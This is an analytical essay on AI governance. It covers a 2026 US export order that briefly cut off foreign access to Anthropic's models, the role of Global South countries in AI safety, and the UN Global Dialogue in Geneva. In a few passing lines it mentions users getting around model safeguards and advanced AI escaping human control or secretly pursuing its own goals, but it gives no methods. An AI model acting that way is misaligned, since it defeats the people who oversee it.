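*Europe 2031* came out on 11 June 2026. The next day the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable, which users had been without for about two and a half weeks.

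Europe 2031 had placed the cut-off in 2029, and the order supports its central warning that Washington is able and willing to withdraw a frontier model overnight. But in the scenario the United States rations AI because compute is scarce, whereas in June it cited national security. Negele thought the motives were a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic and a real fear that users could get around the model's safeguards. The order therefore provides little evidence for or against Juijn's claim that scarcity will make European customers dispensable.

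The events of June also support Weiler's doubt about autonomy. The US government restricted access by nationality, wherever people were, so a copy of Fable running in a Norwegian data centre would still have been unavailable to Norwegians. The authors can reply that Washington would have hesitated if Europe had held 15 per cent of the world's compute, which June's events can't test because Europe held about 5 per cent. But the government left the controls in place for more than two weeks while American customers were locked out too. A government willing to accept that for the sake of security might not be easily deterred by a threat to some data centres.

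The order counts against Weiler on the question of companies and countries. The US government made one of the most powerful AI companies in the world, an American one, withdraw its best product. Access returned after two weeks of talks between the company and the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. European users had to wait for the two to reach a deal, whichever side had more leverage.

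The June cut-off is no evidence of how much damage a cut-off does, because Anthropic had released Fable only three days before the order and hardly any European business could have come to depend on it. Kaltheuner cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that other models now catch up with the frontier in three to four months on average. If that holds, even a permanent ban would leave Europe only a few months behind, as in Weiler's story about cheaper copies, provided Europeans could still get the models that catch up. Negele says that China has recently begun to restrict access to some of its open models. A long ban on a model that European firms had already built into their products would be a much better test of the damage.

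## The Global South: what wider participation could change

A search of Weiler's posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum found no discussion of AI in the Global South, a loose term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, most of them low- or middle-income. In her response to *Europe 2031*, Weiler asks how Europe could help overcome the coordination problem of global AI governance. She is also careful about generalising from Europe. When she gave women's suffrage as an example of systemic change, she limited the claim to European societies because she didn't know others well enough. Other people have made the case for including the Global South, but nothing in her writing shows whether she would accept it.

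### Leverage without a leading AI company

Research on how to prevent an AI catastrophe mostly concerns the United States, China and Europe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) give the example of Open Philanthropy, by far the field's leading funder, which preferred specialists in the US, the EU, the UK or China when it was hiring for AI policy jobs in September 2023. They think researchers have assumed that other countries can play only a marginal role. They argue that India, Singapore, Brazil and certain coalitions could have real influence over whether AI causes a global catastrophe. They describe several ways to exert that influence, each of which depends on a condition being met.

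| Means of influence | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Regulating the computers that train advanced models | The country builds a powerful enough supercomputer, or hosts data centres that cloud companies use for training |
| Regulating the work of people who rate models' answers | Human ratings remain important in training, and companies keep hiring raters there |
| Regulating people who adapt freely downloadable models | Developers keep releasing powerful models openly |
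| Shaping international rules and institutions | International governance becomes a main route to safety |

The obvious difficulty is that few countries build advanced AI, and a company that dislikes India's rules can train its model somewhere else. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* cites an older count in which 101 of 109 leading machine-learning models came from the US, Western Europe or China, and two came from Egypt. Computing power is similarly concentrated. In the *Europe 2031* forecast, the rest of the world has 11 per cent of it, and that share includes rich countries such as Japan.

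But this objection would be weaker if the United States and China adopted strict rules. Companies would then have a reason to look for the most permissive country with enough computers, and that country's laws would matter to everyone. So the Global South's influence over training is small for now, and probably depends on how strict the leading powers are.

The other conditions are also uncertain. Developers can use AI systems instead of people to rate answers, which would reduce the demand for human raters. With open models, some countries would matter mainly because someone there could turn a fairly safe model into a dangerous one, and governments would struggle to police people doing this on rented machines.

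Abungu and colleagues rely on historical analogy for the claim about international rules. Developing countries argued in climate negotiations that a low-carbon transition would hinder their growth, and in patent disputes that public health should come first. Both arguments affected international rules. This is good evidence that countries without the leading industries can influence a treaty, but their influence won't necessarily improve safety. Abungu and colleagues themselves ask what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development.

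### What these countries have to lose

Abungu also co-wrote a later paper, which turns from what the Global South could do to why it should want to. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect AI that matches or exceeds people at economically valuable work to do particular damage where institutions are weak and economies depend on cheap labour. They give six reasons for concern:

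- a harsher economy
- more destructive armed conflict
- longer-lasting authoritarian rule
- mass manipulation
- the further subordination of local cultures
- catastrophe, possibly human extinction, if developers cannot make AI systems act on human values

The economic argument is that if AI can do telemarketing, IT services and other online work, companies in rich countries may automate this work at home instead of sending it abroad. Robots could later have the same effect on manufacturing, and poorer countries would lose the exports they had hoped would make them richer. Most of the profits would go to the countries that own the AI. This is plausible, but cheap AI could also help countries with few doctors or engineers, and nobody knows yet which effect would be larger.

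Their example from Myanmar is stronger because it describes something that has already happened. Less than 1 per cent of the population had internet access in 2011, when the country was emerging from decades of isolation, and about 44 per cent had it by 2020. Access gave people information and new ways to earn a living, but some used online platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence.

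Five of the six reasons would apply even if AI systems never escaped human control, so an official could accept most of the paper while remaining sceptical about extinction risk. The two papers also define the Global South differently. The earlier one gives Singapore as a leading example of an influential Global South country, while the later one excludes it. The countries most exposed to harm are often not the ones with data centres or diplomatic influence, although India is arguably both exposed and influential.

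### The view from Nigeria

Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Ibadan, describes a polite pause when people hear about the job, as if they doubted that it was really AI safety. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, Oladimeji (2026) argues that the work is AI safety, partly because somebody has to decide whose values an AI system learns. Oladimeji builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English, and has found that what AI systems learn from Western data about mental distress or social norms is often wrong in West Africa.

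Translation is also difficult. *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety* describes its author's attempt to translate a flyer for schoolchildren in northern Nigeria. The author borrowed words or used the closest available phrase, but often found that the meaning was lost.

Oladimeji says most of the people who rate models' answers are Western, while Abungu, Malonza and Adan treat the Global South as an important place for this work. Both could be partly right about whose values the models learn, since a rater in Nairobi may be applying instructions written in San Francisco. If so, hiring more African raters would change little unless Africans also helped write the instructions.

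Misreading a patient's distress can do serious harm, but it is weak evidence about whether a more advanced system would resist human control. Oladimeji also argues that where regulators are weak, people may gradually lose meaningful oversight of AI as governments adopt surveillance tools and disinformation spreads. This argument comes closer to catastrophic risk, though the post supports it with experience rather than figures. The post also says that Africa's AI safety workers can be counted on two hands. After a commenter listed several researchers and centres, Oladimeji conceded there was more activity than outsiders could see.

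A Canadian commenter then recommended an essay by Anton Leicht, who wants middle powers to spend less effort on global governance and treat AI safety as a matter of national interest. Oladimeji largely agreed, saying that Nigerian officials see talk of existential risk as abstract and Western, but respond immediately to the fear that foreign companies will profit from Nigerian data and labour while Nigeria gets the disruption.

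However, Oladimeji thought the advice suited Canada or Britain better than Nigeria. Those countries have working institutions and economies large enough for AI developers to notice what they want. Nigeria has more than 200 million people but almost no representation where governments and companies make the rules, so it first has to join those discussions. Oladimeji also expected training in AI safety to serve both national and global interests, because officials who understood the risks would contribute more to international negotiations. That may be true of some officials, but those who mainly worry about their country being left behind could just as easily use the training to argue for faster access to AI.

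A community organiser in Nigeria had made a related case in October 2025, in an essay for a competition on longtermism. The organiser wanted more training for policymakers, councils on long-term technological risks at bodies such as the African Union, and a real say for poorer countries in global decisions. The essay also addressed the objection that longtermists should concentrate on the cities where the AI labs are. The organiser argued that this would be right if a misaligned AI emerged tomorrow, but that if AI changes society gradually, institutions everywhere will affect who benefits and who governs.

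Much of the disagreement about priorities stems from different expectations about timelines. Someone who expects AI to escape control within two or three years has little reason to fund a new council in Addis Ababa, because hiring its staff would probably take that long. The case for funding it is much stronger if you expect decades of upheaval.

### Geneva, July 2026

The UN invited nearly every country to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, as Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*,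 but the United States took little or no part.

Development was part of the Dialogue's purpose from the start. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, includes helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, went further and called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) made seven requests. The statement does not give any single government's position, but it is a useful guide to what many of them want. The right-hand column below is an inference about how each request would look to somebody worried mainly about catastrophe.

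| Request | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Treat national training data as a sovereign resource | Little direct effect |
| Finance AI infrastructure, including through a proposed global fund | Puts powerful computers in more places that inspectors would have to cover |
| Expand partnerships that build AI skills | Helpful if they train people to test and regulate AI |
| Make knowledge sharing and technology transfer mandatory | Could spread dangerous capabilities along with safety methods |
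| Promote open-source AI | Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it |
| Make national rules compatible rather than identical | Allows local experiments but could leave a permissive country for companies to use |
| Give developing countries a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluations | Could improve the tests and make more countries willing to follow them |

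An agenda built around catastrophe would probably begin with limits on the most dangerous systems and ways to check that companies obey them, whereas the South Centre mostly asks for more AI in more countries. The sharpest conflict is over open models. The South Centre values them because they can be adapted to local languages and free a country from dependence on one supplier, but Abungu, Malonza and Adan list adapting those same models as a possible cause of disaster. A compromise might offer poorer countries cheap, guaranteed access to the most capable models without giving them the model files, but the Fable order showed how quickly Washington can withdraw such access.

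The Dialogue produced a summary by its chairs. According to CADE, the chairs call for investment in computing power, data and skills, and say that countries need the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as access to it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN has no authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments. The Dialogue has therefore done very little so far to control frontier AI, though it was a first meeting and had other aims.

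A forum this large could delay urgent decisions if they had to wait for it, since 163 delegations would never agree on an emergency response as quickly as one government. But the Geneva forum doesn't prevent the United States and China from making their own agreement sooner. The trade-off between speed and wider participation would come with a body that had binding powers. A sensible design might let a small group act in an emergency and give the wider membership a say over what counts as one. The leading powers would still have to accept that arrangement, and the American absence from Geneva is not encouraging.

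The meeting also exposed disagreements within the Global South. Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, helped launch a Global South network on trustworthy AI in India in February 2026. Yet she and Gupta, who works at the lab, criticise the assumption that greater access to AI is inherently desirable. They ask who profits from its spread and whether it helps development. They want mandatory disclosures from AI companies and enforceable red lines, and complain that the Dialogue largely ignored AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. On these points they are closer to many people who worry about catastrophe than to the South Centre.

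Countries also have very different capabilities. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, sort them into types, including one for Pacific island and Caribbean states. Giving "the Global South" a seat therefore doesn't settle whether the seat should go to India's government, that government's critics or a small island with no AI industry. The belief that more AI will be good for poor countries looks like a worldview-level assumption in Weiler's sense, and people in those countries dispute it too.

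### Fair decisions and better ones

Many advocates argue from fairness. At India's AI summit in February 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues (2025) argue as young advocates that governance cannot be truly global without their active involvement. The fairness argument needs evidence that AI will affect people who have no say over it. The concentration of AI development and the harm in Myanmar after an earlier technology spread there provide a good deal of that evidence. The argument does not depend on wider participation producing wiser decisions, just as people can support universal suffrage without showing that it improves budgets. But a fair process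 could still choose to spread dangerous technology faster.

The claim that participation improves decisions needs more support, and the evidence for it is mostly about how people use AI. At the launch of the Global South network, Aneja argued that local organisations can identify risks that laboratory tests miss (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). Oladimeji's experience with West African languages fits this argument. A hypothetical example is a developer that judges a model safe to release because British hospitals could repair their software quickly after an attack, without asking whether hospitals in northern Nigeria could do the same.

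Nobody in this debate has shown that wider participation would help researchers determine whether an advanced system is secretly pursuing its own goals, though a field that recruits from only a few countries will miss some talented people. For risks that arise in use, a company could test fairly cheaply whether wider participation helps. It could give the same unreleased model to its usual testers and to an equally skilled group in Lagos and Dhaka, with the same time and budget, and count the serious failures that only one group found.
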